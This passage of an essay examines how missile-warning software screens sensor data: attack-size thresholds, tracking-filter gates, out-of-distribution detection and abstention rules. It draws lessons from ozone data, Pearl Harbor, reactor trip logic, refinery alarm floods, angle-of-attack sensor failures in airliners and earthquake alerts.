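The Soviet Union planned to accept much heavier losses. Podvig cites a document suggesting that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country that considers this sufficient can wait out a small attack, provided that someone survives to order retaliation.

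Command links are harder to protect. A 1981 Pentagon study estimated that attacks on the American command system might begin only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile emerged from the water. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. A smaller size threshold would not have helped much, since even an instant alarm left too little time. Backup command posts and communications would have helped more, because they make waiting less dangerous. Partly for that reason, Chambers and colleagues recommend making both the forces and the command system better able to survive an attack.

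### How governments use size

The clearest published example of a warning system that took attack size into account is Soviet. Podvig writes that the system graded its alarms by threat level, with labels such as "a single target," "a group of targets" and "a massive launch." Lower command centers may have had to confirm some alarms before the General Staff received them, while an alarm for a massive launch may have gone up the chain automatically and been evaluated afterward. If so, the apparent size of the attack would have determined how fast a warning traveled, but a small attack would still have produced one.

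Soviet leaders could also consider the size of an attack themselves. According to an interview Podvig cites, they might not have retaliated against a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

Russia's current nuclear policy mentions the size of an attack for some weapons but not for others. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off)" of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones, hypersonic weapons and other aerial vehicles that then cross the Russian border. According to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*, President Vladimir Putin announced this condition in September 2024 as an addition to the 2020 policy, which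 had mentioned only ballistic missiles.

The policy gives no number for "massive." The word is probably there because drones often cross the Russian border during the war with Ukraine, and a small raid could meet the condition without that word.

The condition on ballistic missiles sets no minimum size. It requires only reliable data on a launch of missiles attacking Russia or its allies, so read literally, it would cover a very small attack. Another condition, also with no minimum size, covers enemy action against critical facilities whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Russian officials evidently did not want to exclude a small strike on command links. None of the conditions commits Russia to respond, and the policy's principles include uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. Podvig thinks the language on launch warnings may be there partly to create that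 uncertainty.

The United States has not published a number either. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff added "launch under attack" to their dictionary of military terms around 1979, their definition did not say how large the attack had to be. Builder and his RAND colleagues had treated the question as open in 1975, writing that a credible policy would need "attack assessment thresholds" for considering a launch, and decisions about how much confidence to require and whether to wait for confirmed explosions on American soil.

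In the process that Chambers and colleagues describe, human analysts still judge whether an attack's size is plausible. An analyst can interpret five missiles differently in a quiet week, during a war in Europe, or after a threat from North Korea. To reproduce that judgment, a programmer would need a separate threshold for each situation and someone with the authority to say which situation the country was in.

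## How can a system discard bad data without discarding a new kind of attack?

The software can run a size check only after it has recognized something as a missile. Before that, it has to decide which readings to use, usually by comparing them with known patterns. Anomaly rejection discards readings that don't match, such as those from sun glints, electrical noise and garbled messages. But a new kind of weapon can also produce readings that match no known pattern, so a system that discards all of them could miss an attack.

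### How a tracking filter rejects a reading

A tracking filter is a program that estimates an object's position and speed and updates the estimate with each new sensor reading. Many filters first put each reading through a validation gate, a test that Or analyzes in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025). It has four steps:

1. The filter predicts the next measurement from the object's estimated position and speed.
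2. It calculates the expected error, allowing for mistakes in both the prediction and the sensor.
3. It subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement, scales the difference by the expected error and squares the result.
4. If this squared distance is above a threshold, the filter ignores the reading.

For a radar that measures an object's range and bearing, with unrelated errors in each, the squared distance is

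*d*² = (range difference / expected range error)² + (bearing difference / expected bearing error)²

If the filter's assumptions are correct and the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that a genuine reading scores below a threshold *τ* is 1 − e^(−*τ*/2). Setting that probability to 99% gives a threshold of 9.21. A reading that is off by two expected errors in range and one in bearing scores 4 + 1 = 5 and passes, while one that is off by three in range and two in bearing scores 9 + 4 = 13 and fails.

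A 99% gate rejects one genuine reading in 100, but this rarely matters because the filter can wait for the next one. The gate also removes much of the clutter. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a gate can reduce the readings that might belong to one track from dozens to a handful in dense traffic.

### Why a maneuver looks like an error

The 99% figure holds only if the object moves as the filter assumes. A ballistic warhead in space is easy to predict because gravity determines nearly all of its path, but an object that can turn is harder to predict.

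Suppose a radar measures an object every ten seconds, with an expected error of 300 meters in each direction. The gate accepts readings up to about 910 meters from the prediction. If the object begins turning with a sideways acceleration of 20 meters per second squared, about twice the pull of gravity, it will be 1,000 meters from its predicted position at the next measurement, and the filter will reject a correct reading.

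After another ten seconds, the object is 4,000 meters off the path. The expected error grows while the filter has no new readings, but the gate would not accept the object again until that error had more than quadrupled, to about 1,300 meters. One wrong rejection can therefore lead to others until the filter loses the object. *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (2026), a paper on missile interception, warns that an unexpected maneuver can make a filter overconfident before its estimates drift away from the target.

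Engineers have partial remedies. An adaptive filter increases its expected error when readings differ from its prediction, but this does not show which way the object is turning, and a filter that adapts quickly also reacts to noise. Another method runs several filters at once, each assuming a different kind of motion, and blends their estimates. *Deep Uncertainty-aware Tracking for Maneuvering Targets* (2024) tested this method in simulation and found it very accurate when its assumptions matched the target's motion but much less accurate when they did not. The method therefore helps most with maneuvers that engineers have already anticipated.

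Routine adjustment can make a gate too strict. Engineers often set the expected error from the scatter of recent readings. If they use only readings that passed the gate, they exclude the most scattered ones, so the expected error comes out too small. This happens even when the filter's model is exactly right, as Or shows. By Or's formula, a 99% gate in two dimensions understates the squared error by only about 5%. A 90% gate understates it by 26%, and after one adjustment it would reject 18% of genuine readings instead of 10%. If engineers kept adjusting it this way, it would end up rejecting about 45%. Or's correction removes the bias.

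A gate is much less dangerous if the system keeps the readings it rejects. A reading that fails the gate does not fit an existing track, but several rejected readings could form a new one. In the example, the errors of 1,000 and 4,000 meters lie on a smooth curve, whereas random errors would probably scatter on both sides of the prediction. Richter and Tom cite a similar 2021 proposal by Chinese researchers to reduce false alarms in early warning by combining several radar scans within a prediction gate.

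### Can machine learning recognize the unfamiliar?

A machine-learning classifier has a similar problem with out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes two common ways to detect them. One measures how far an input's features are from those of the training examples, often with the same scaled distance that a validation gate uses. The other treats low confidence in the classifier's answer as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

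Li and colleagues argue that neither method measures unfamiliarity. A classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes from one another, and a new object may not differ in those features. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the distance method could pick out dogs. The method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. Confidence can mislead too, since a classifier may have low confidence in its label for a blurry picture of a cat but high confidence when it labels a dog as a truck.

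A missile classifier could make the same mistake. If it learned to tell ballistic missiles apart by how brightly and how long their engines burn, it might identify a new weapon on an old rocket as the old missile with high confidence.

Adding an "unknown" category does not necessarily help. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes a system meant to assign radio signals from unfamiliar drones to such a category. But Li and colleagues found that training with an "unseen" class does not remove the basic problem, and neither do larger models or more data. The features that best reveal one kind of unfamiliar input are often poor at revealing another, and engineers do not know in advance which kind will appear.

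There are also formal limits on how well an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect many kinds of unfamiliar data. Fang, Li and colleagues studied these limits in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They called detection "learnable" if, with enough training data, an algorithm's average error would approach the lowest that its type of model could achieve. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no algorithm can meet this standard in every possible case. An algorithm can fail when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, and sometimes even when they do not.

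The same paper proves that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) found that detection becomes possible if a fixed minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar data. Detecting a new weapon is therefore not necessarily hopeless. A weapon that differs greatly from known missiles in something the sensors measure may be easy to flag, while one that resembles an airliner may not be.

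Experimental results are also mixed. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading models that handle both images and text, and all did much worse on its hardest unusual images than on ordinary ones. One scored about 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models may do better, but the paper argues that making models larger does not by itself remove the problem. *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that CLIP, a widely used general image model, did poorly at spotting unfamiliar objects in specialized industrial images of almonds. Missile-warning data are also specialized, and there are few real examples for training.

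Detectors sometimes score poorly because the test is flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that mistakenly included a class from the training data among its "unknown" examples. Correcting the mistake raised a detector's score from 0.326 to 0.911. Even a good score may be a poor guide to performance on a different task, since *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that rankings of detectors do not transfer from one dataset to another.

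*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors that reliably separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar images overlapped heavily, which made them much less useful for telling those kinds apart. This may be the most troubling result for missile warning, because a high score could likewise show that a reading was strange without showing whether a broken sensor or a new weapon caused it.

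### The ozone readings that NASA did not throw away

In May 1985, British scientists reported a large springtime fall in ozone above Halley Bay, their Antarctic station. In the popular account of the ozone hole's discovery, NASA's satellite had measured the same fall, but its software had discarded the low readings as anomalies.

The NASA scientists who worked on the data say this is wrong. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, printed a letter from one of them, Richard McPeters, who blamed the myth on a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year. The software marked ozone values below 180 Dobson units, the usual unit, as possible errors but did not delete them. It marked them because nobody had reliably measured such low values before 1983.

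NASA was processing data about nine months late, so it did not reach the October 1983 readings until mid-1984, when the number of flags jumped. Bhartia and McPeters write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that staff found the problem within hours and analyzed it within days. The staff first suspected the aging satellite but quickly ruled that out.

The NASA team then compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units. That figure was wrong because the station's staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. New data from the station confirmed the satellite's findings in October 1984, and in December the team submitted a summary to a conference, five months before the British paper appeared.

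The myth is partly true, because NASA's software did reject many Antarctic readings. It calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process values far outside that range until the team extended the profiles downward.

Flagging the readings worked well, because the data survived and the sudden rise in flags led people to investigate. The delay came mainly because a faulty second source contradicted the correct first one. NASA could wait months for better data, far longer than a missile-warning officer would have.

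### The radar contact that had an explanation

At Pearl Harbor, the mistake was to treat a new event as a familiar one. Private Joseph Lockard's radar shift was due to end at 7:00 on the morning of the attack, but he was still at the screen at 7:02 because the truck to breakfast had not arrived. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*, he said he first suspected a fault because the echo was the largest he had ever seen. When he reported it, the information center told him everything was all right, but he insisted on speaking to an officer.

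The officer, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, told him not to worry about it. According to the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, Tyler had heard a radio station on his way to work that made him suspect American B-17 bombers were flying in. He had seen the center operate only once before and had little idea of his duties. He later told Vintage Aviation News, in *The Officer Who Could Have Thwarted the Attack on Pearl Harbor…But Didn’t*, that he also thought the radar crew were too inexperienced to have seen a flight of B-17s before.

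Tyler's guess was reasonable, because B-17s were due from San Francisco that day, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. But the B-17s did not explain the size of the echo. The first Japanese wave had more than 180 aircraft, according to Newsday. The first bombs fell at 7:55, nearly an hour after Lockard noticed the echo.

Software that compares radar contacts with announced flights could repeat Tyler's mistake if it checks only whether a flight is due. A better rule would also compare the number of aircraft, their course and their timing with the announced flight, and report anything that flight did not explain. Announced rocket launches need the same checks, because an attacker could time a missile to coincide with one.

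### Weapons that fail the usual checks

Some weapons that already exist would fail checks designed for ballistic missiles.

| Weapon | How it differs from a ballistic missile | Check it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic glider | Flies lower after launch and can turn | Validation gate, predicted impact point |
| Orbital weapon | Launch looks like a satellite's, and it can approach from the south | Predicted impact point, confirmation by northern radars |
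| Cruise missile | Gives off little heat and flies low | Infrared detection, two-sensor rule |
| Drone | Gives off little heat and flies low and slowly | Infrared detection, two-sensor rule, minimum-speed filter |

A hypersonic glider rides a rocket into the upper atmosphere, then separates and glides to its target. An infrared satellite can detect the rocket normally, but problems can arise when software predicts where the object should enter a radar beam. A ground radar can detect an object 1,000 kilometers up from about 3,400 kilometers away, but one at 40 kilometers from only about 700. These distances ignore the slight bending of radio waves. At five kilometers per second, a glider at the lower height would pass over the radar less than two and a half minutes after becoming visible. Before it came into view, a corroboration rule based on a ballistic path might have counted the empty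 radar screen as evidence of a false alarm.

An orbital weapon circles part of the Earth and then fires a braking rocket to drop onto its target. The Soviet Union deployed one in the late 1960s. Until it brakes, such a weapon has no impact point to predict. The moon echoes of 1960 had none either, and that was a good reason to doubt them. But a system that discarded all data without a predicted impact point would also discard an orbital weapon that had not yet braked.

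Even a confirmed detection of a cruise missile may not reveal whether its warhead is nuclear. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who argued that this is virtually impossible to tell once a Tomahawk cruise missile is in flight. They found that Chinese military writings treat the detection of cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly as a way to defend against them, not as grounds for nuclear retaliation. That makes sense, because weak evidence may justify trying to shoot something down but not starting a nuclear war.

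Classification can also go wrong. Strategic Command's instruction on missile warning sorts ballistic missiles into types and includes "event mistyping" among the errors it expects. According to the passage Hayes quotes, the type determines what commanders do next, so theater units must correct their first report if new data change the assessment. If no type fit an unfamiliar weapon, an operator or program would have to choose the nearest match, as Tyler did.

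### Drop it, act on it or pass it on

Dropping odd data carries little risk when the data are raw sensor readings, and a system has to drop most of those because no person could look at millions a second. The risk grows later in the process, when each item may represent a whole missile track. Aircraft computers have rejected correct readings from working sensors, with serious consequences.

Acting on odd data avoids discarding a new kind of attack but causes more false alarms. Theater warning, where false alarms do less harm, comes closer to this approach. Under the instruction, the Missile Warning Center is to give troops a "worst case" account of an event while pointing out any information it knows to be false.

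The third response is to abstain and pass the data to a person, which is most useful if the system also gives the reason. Instead of just "unknown object", the system could report that a satellite detected a known type of rocket, the object then left the predicted path by more than three times the expected error, both sensors passed their last tests, and no announced launch matches. A glider could produce that combination, but a sunlit cloud probably could not. With separate reasons, the officer can start to distinguish a fault from a weapon, which a single unfamiliarity score does not allow.

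The number of cases should be manageable. If software sent someone 1% of the potential missile events that Space Force personnel already review, that person would have to examine about two a day.

### When is abstention worth its cost?

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for abstention in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *r* for passing the case to a person, a program should abstain whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 − *r*. When *r* is 0.1, for example, the program should answer only if it is at least 90% sure.

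In missile warning, the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *M* the cost of dismissing a real one, *F* the cost of accepting a false one and *A* the cost of abstaining. The program should abstain when

*A*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *A*/*F*

The program should dismiss the report below that range and accept it above that range. If the range is empty, abstaining is never worthwhile.

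The range of probabilities in which the software should pass a case to an officer depends on the decision being made. Suppose the decision is whether to alert bomber crews, and a false alert counts as a loss of 1, a missed attack as 100 and an officer's review as 2. A review is then a greater loss than a false alert, so the software should alert the crews without one whenever the probability of an attack is above about 1%. For a recommendation to launch missiles, the losses might be 10,000 for a false alarm, 100 for failing to launch promptly and 10 for a review. The software should then pass on every case in which the probability of an attack is between 10% and 99.9%.

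Chow's rule also supports reviewing unlikely reports. In the earlier peacetime example, a satellite alarm had a 0.1% chance of being real. Sending it to an officer for review is worthwhile if the review does less than a thousandth as much harm as dismissing a real attack. Using a few minutes of the officer's time surely does less harm than that.

Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities, which are hardest to get for unfamiliar data. A program that is 99% sure a dog is a truck will not abstain. A warning system therefore also needs to check whether an input is far from its training data, and to abstain if it is, even when its confidence is high. Judging by the work on out-of-distribution detection, that check will miss some new weapons.

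A deadline weakens the case for abstention because the review takes time and a rushed reviewer makes more mistakes. In the next table, which uses invented figures, either kind of mistake causes 100 units of harm. The harm from abstaining is the harm from delay plus the expected harm from the reviewer's errors.

| Time for review | Harm from delay | Chance that the reviewer is wrong | Cost of abstaining | Abstain if the chance of attack is |
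|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 | 8% | 10 | 10% to 90% |
| 4 minutes | 5 | 20% | 25 | 25% to 75% |
| 1 minute | 10 | 40% | 50 | Never |

A reviewer with ten minutes can call a radar site or wait for another sensor. With only one minute, the reviewer may know nothing that the program doesn't, and sending them the case mostly wastes time. Gliders can shorten the time available by staying below the radar's horizon for longer.

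The system's designers need to choose a default for each use of the warning in case the reviewer doesn't answer in time. The system could send the alarm to people in the target area by default, because they can leave their shelters if it proves false. The safer default for a recommendation to launch nuclear missiles is to withhold it, because a President can order a launch later but cannot recall the missiles.

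## What have plants, aircraft and earthquake alerts shown about automatic signal checks?

There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so there is no record of how a missile-warning rule performs in one. Civilian engineers have much better evidence, because reactors, refineries, airliners and earthquake networks have checked their own sensors automatically for decades, and investigators usually publish the cause when a check fails badly.

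### Why reactors shut down on two votes

A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down, or "trips," the reactor when a measurement such as pressure, temperature or neutron level passes a safe limit. In a typical pressurized-water reactor, the most common kind, three or four separate channels measure each quantity. Each channel has its own sensor, wiring and power supply, and signals for a trip when its reading passes the limit. The system shuts down the reactor when two channels measuring the same quantity signal for a trip.

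With this voting logic, one faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. The fourth channel is most useful during maintenance, because technicians can take one channel out for testing and still have two-out-of-three voting among the rest. In a plant with only three channels, they usually set the one under test to vote for a trip, so that one more vote triggers it. The plant's license conditions limit how long a channel may stay out of service, so the response to a missing sensor is decided in advance.

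Designers can favor tripping a reactor, or shutting it down, because shutdown is a safe default. A trip cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in. A power failure has the same effect. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $40 per megawatt-hour, a false trip costs about $1 million a day in lost sales, but it rarely hurts anyone.

Even this default is safe only if cooling continues, because just after a trip the fuel still gives off 6% or 7% of the heat it produced at full power. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

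Voting also doesn't protect against faults that come after the vote. In February 1983, the sensors and logic at the Salem plant in New Jersey sent a signal to shut down the reactor, but both circuit breakers that should have cut the current to the control rods stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The manual switch worked because it also powered a second coil in the breakers, which the automatic signal did not use. The same breakers had failed three days earlier, but the staff did not notice because an operator had pressed the switch at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then had plants connect the automatic signal to the second coil as well. Like the faulty chip at NORAD in 1980, the breakers came after all the redundant sensors.

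### How plants limit the number of alarms

Refineries and chemical plants shut down automatically in the most dangerous conditions, but most of their alarms require an operator to act. The two best-known guides to managing these alarms are EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by a British-based association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart are both aligned with EEMUA 191. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including those from fire, gas and emergency systems.

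ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a fault or abnormal condition "requiring a response," according to Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*, so a message that requires no response should not be an alarm. EEMUA's criteria for a good alarm, listed in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, also exclude alarms that duplicate another or arrive too late to be useful.

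Engineers apply these definitions through rationalization, a review in which they decide which alarms to keep and record the reason for each. They usually set priorities with a grid that combines the severity of the consequences with the time the operator has to respond, according to a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2022). A fault that could injure someone within five minutes would get high priority, and one that could spoil a batch by evening would get low priority.

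Suppression hides alarms that are true but useless at the moment. For example, a low-flow alarm is no use after someone has switched off the pump, so software can turn the alarm off whenever the pump is off. NIH also describes software that temporarily removes a burst of expected alarms. Operators can hide a nuisance alarm themselves for a while, which engineers call shelving. Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms* treats shelving as needing a defined process. Suppression resembles a corroboration rule because it uses one piece of evidence to withhold a warning based on another. It also has the same weakness, since software that wrongly records the pump as off will hide a low-flow alarm that the operator needs.

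The guides also set numerical targets. The automation company Emerson gives typical values:

| Measure | Target | Take action if |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Alarms per operator in 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share of alarms with low priority | About 80% | Under 50% |

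An alarm flood is a period when alarms come faster than the operator can handle them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and counts the flood as over when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

Space Force personnel track 6,500 potential missile events each month, or about nine an hour. That average would meet the hourly target even if one person handled every event, but it is only partly reassuring because alarms in a real emergency come in bursts.

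### Milford Haven, July 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, part of it exploded. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel. The liquid overflowed through the relief system into a drum and piping that could not handle so much of it. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited.

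The two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the full investigation report of 1997. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have faced about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the level that counts as a flood. Priorities were little help in choosing among them, because 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms had high priority, compared with the roughly 5% that the later guides recommend.

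Better alarm management would have given the operators more time to think, but it would not have corrected the display of the valve. Three Mile Island had a similar problem in 1979, when a control room light showed that a relief valve had received the signal to close, although the valve had stuck open. At Milford Haven, a plausibility check could have caught the error, because liquid was flowing into the vessel and none was leaving, which could not continue for long with the outlet open. The operators could not easily make that comparison themselves because they lacked overview displays, which HSE listed among the causes.

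HSE also criticized the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have shut down. Shutting down was the safe default, but people were reluctant to do it because it is expensive.

### Two frozen vanes and a working one

Aircraft accidents provide the most precise evidence, because flight recorders preserve each sensor's readings and investigators can reconstruct what the software did with them. The next four cases involve angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which is measured by small vanes on the fuselage. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

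On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea off Canet-Plage, France, killing all seven people on board. The flight was a systems check before the airline returned the plane to its owner, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the fuselage without protecting the vanes of the angle-of-attack sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water inside two of the three sensors froze at high altitude and fixed their vanes at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising.

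The crew then slowed down at about 3,000 feet to see the automatic stall protections work. Airbus's manual called for doing this no lower than 10,000 feet. The computers were still receiving a cruise reading of 4 degrees, so the protections never came on. The third vane was working and set off a stall warning at 99 knots. The crew lost control, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the warning began.

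A later incident shows why a working third sensor did not help. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's accident investigators, describes the logic on the A321, a longer version of the A320:

1. The flight computers average all three angles.
2. If one angle differs from the average by more than a set amount, they reject the unit that supplied it.
3. As long as they have not rejected unit 1 or unit 2, they use only those two for further calculations.

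Suppose two vanes are stuck at 4 degrees and the third correctly reads 16. The average is 8, so the stuck vanes are 4 degrees from it and the correct one is 8 degrees from it. When two vanes are stuck at the same angle, the correct one is always twice as far from the average as they are, so a check against the average rejects it first.

This happened on 5 November 2014, when two vanes froze on an A321 with 109 people on board as it climbed out of Bilbao. The angle at which the protection activates gets smaller as an aircraft speeds up, and it soon fell below the frozen reading. The computers responded to a nonexistent stall by pushing the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute before the captain leveled off. The computers then rejected the third vane, the only one that was right. The crew saw a fault message naming that vane and turned its unit off, which changed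 nothing. Technicians on the ground suggested from the raw readings that the other two might have frozen. About 55 minutes after the trouble began, the crew turned off one of those units, the protection disengaged and the aircraft flew normally.

The same fault caused a missed stall in 2008 and a false one in 2014. A fourth vane of the same design might not have solved the problem, because the same water or cold could freeze three of the four.

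A different kind of check did detect the fault in 2008. The aircraft estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from its takeoff weight minus the fuel it had burned. According to the accident report's findings, quoted by Albright (2016), the two estimates disagreed and a message to check the weight appeared. None of the crew noticed it. The message was also indirect, because it mentioned only the weight and the crew would have had to work out that the vanes might be at fault.

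Airbus later improved the software. A 2016 US Department of Transportation rule required a version better at detecting blocked vanes, including several at once. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a further upgrade on about 1,250 American aircraft, at up to $8,225 each. A vane that stays still while the aircraft changes speed and pitch is suspicious even if the others agree with it, but a simple comparison of the three readings does not check whether each vane is moving.

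### False spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean when its nose suddenly dropped. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the dive to false readings from only one of the Airbus A330's three data units. The other two worked normally, so a vote among the three should have been enough to reject the false readings.

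The faulty unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, which produced brief spikes in the angle-of-attack readings. The flight computers normally averaged the readings from units 1 and 2. To filter out spikes, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds if either unit suddenly disagreed with the other two, then went back to the live readings. A single short spike was over by then, but if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, it passed through the filter and the computers acted on it.

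Peer reviews, safety assessments, simulations and tests in the early 1990s all missed this flaw. It affected a flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate that met the certification standard.

A separate notice from ATSB (2011) describes how Airbus redesigned the filter. The old version disregarded a sensor's earlier faults after each 1.2-second holding period. The new version has no holding period. It monitors whether each unit's readings are consistent over time, and if a unit's readings oscillate, it rejects that unit for the rest of the flight. The drawback is that a unit with a brief fault stays excluded even if it recovers, leaving the aircraft with two.

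### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French investigators' final report of 2012, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers correctly detected that the airspeed readings were inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled.

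A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The vanes that measure angle of attack need enough moving air to give a good reading, so the software treated their readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. That rule makes sense on a runway. Here the ice had cleared, but the aircraft was falling at such a steep angle to the air that the measured speeds still dropped below 60 knots. All three angle readings became invalid, and the warning could not sound without a valid one.

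The warning may have been worse for the pilots than no warning at all. It came back when they correctly lowered the nose and the speed rose above 60 knots, and it stopped when they raised the nose.

This check discarded evidence of a stall because the stall was so extreme, and it treated missing data as if the danger had passed. The software could have kept the warning on until a valid reading showed the aircraft had recovered. Regulators required airlines to replace the type of airspeed probe involved, and investigators recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

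### The system that used one vane

The Boeing 737 MAX had two vanes that measured its angle of attack, but a new automatic system called MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. MCAS pushed the nose down when that vane's reading was too high. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a replacement vane read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. A false vane reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

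The other vane gave a reasonable reading both times, but MCAS did not compare the two vanes' readings. Boeing had intended every aircraft to warn pilots when the vanes disagreed, but because of a software mistake, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

The redesigned MCAS compares the two vanes and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. Switching off is a form of abstention, because with only two vanes a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Boeing could choose this because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. The software also acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

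The computers that run such checks can fail too. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down over the Gulf of Mexico, causing 22 minor injuries. In a summary reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of US accident records, Airbus identified the software design of a flight control computer as a possible contributing factor. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* adds that the event probably happened during a switch between two such computers. The same type of computer monitors the vanes for ice, though neither account connects that monitoring with the incident. Regulators in Europe and the United States ordered corrective action within a month.

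### What a second costs in an earthquake

An earthquake alert is a closer match for missile warning because it must arrive before something already on its way does. Earthquakes produce weak waves that travel at about six kilometers a second and stronger ones that travel at about 3.5. ShakeAlert, the system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs on the West Coast, detects the weak waves and tries to warn people before the strong ones arrive.

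A passing truck could trigger a single station, so ShakeAlert's main detection software generally requires detections from at least four stations. Waiting for these detections creates a zone around the epicenter where the shaking arrives before the alert. If detecting the earthquake and delivering the alert take ten seconds in total, the strong waves have traveled 35 kilometers by the time the alert arrives.

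| Total delay | Radius with no warning | Area with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 35 km | 3,800 km² |
| 11 seconds | 38.5 km | 4,700 km² |
| 13 seconds | 45.5 km | 6,500 km² |
| 15 seconds | 52.5 km | 8,700 km² |

The first extra second adds about 800 square kilometers to the area that gets no warning. The people who lose their warning are close to the epicenter, where shaking is usually worst.

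The delay from requiring one more station depends on where the stations are. Suppose they stand on a square grid, 20 kilometers apart, and a shallow earthquake starts in the middle of one square. The fast waves reach the four nearest stations after about 2.4 seconds. The next nearest are 32 kilometers away, so a fifth station detects the waves only after about 5.3 seconds. Changing the rule from four stations to five would therefore delay the alert by nearly three seconds and, with the delays in the table, increase the area without warning by about two-thirds. Requiring a sixth station would add no further delay, because the eight next-nearest stations are equally far away and detect the waves together.

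### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

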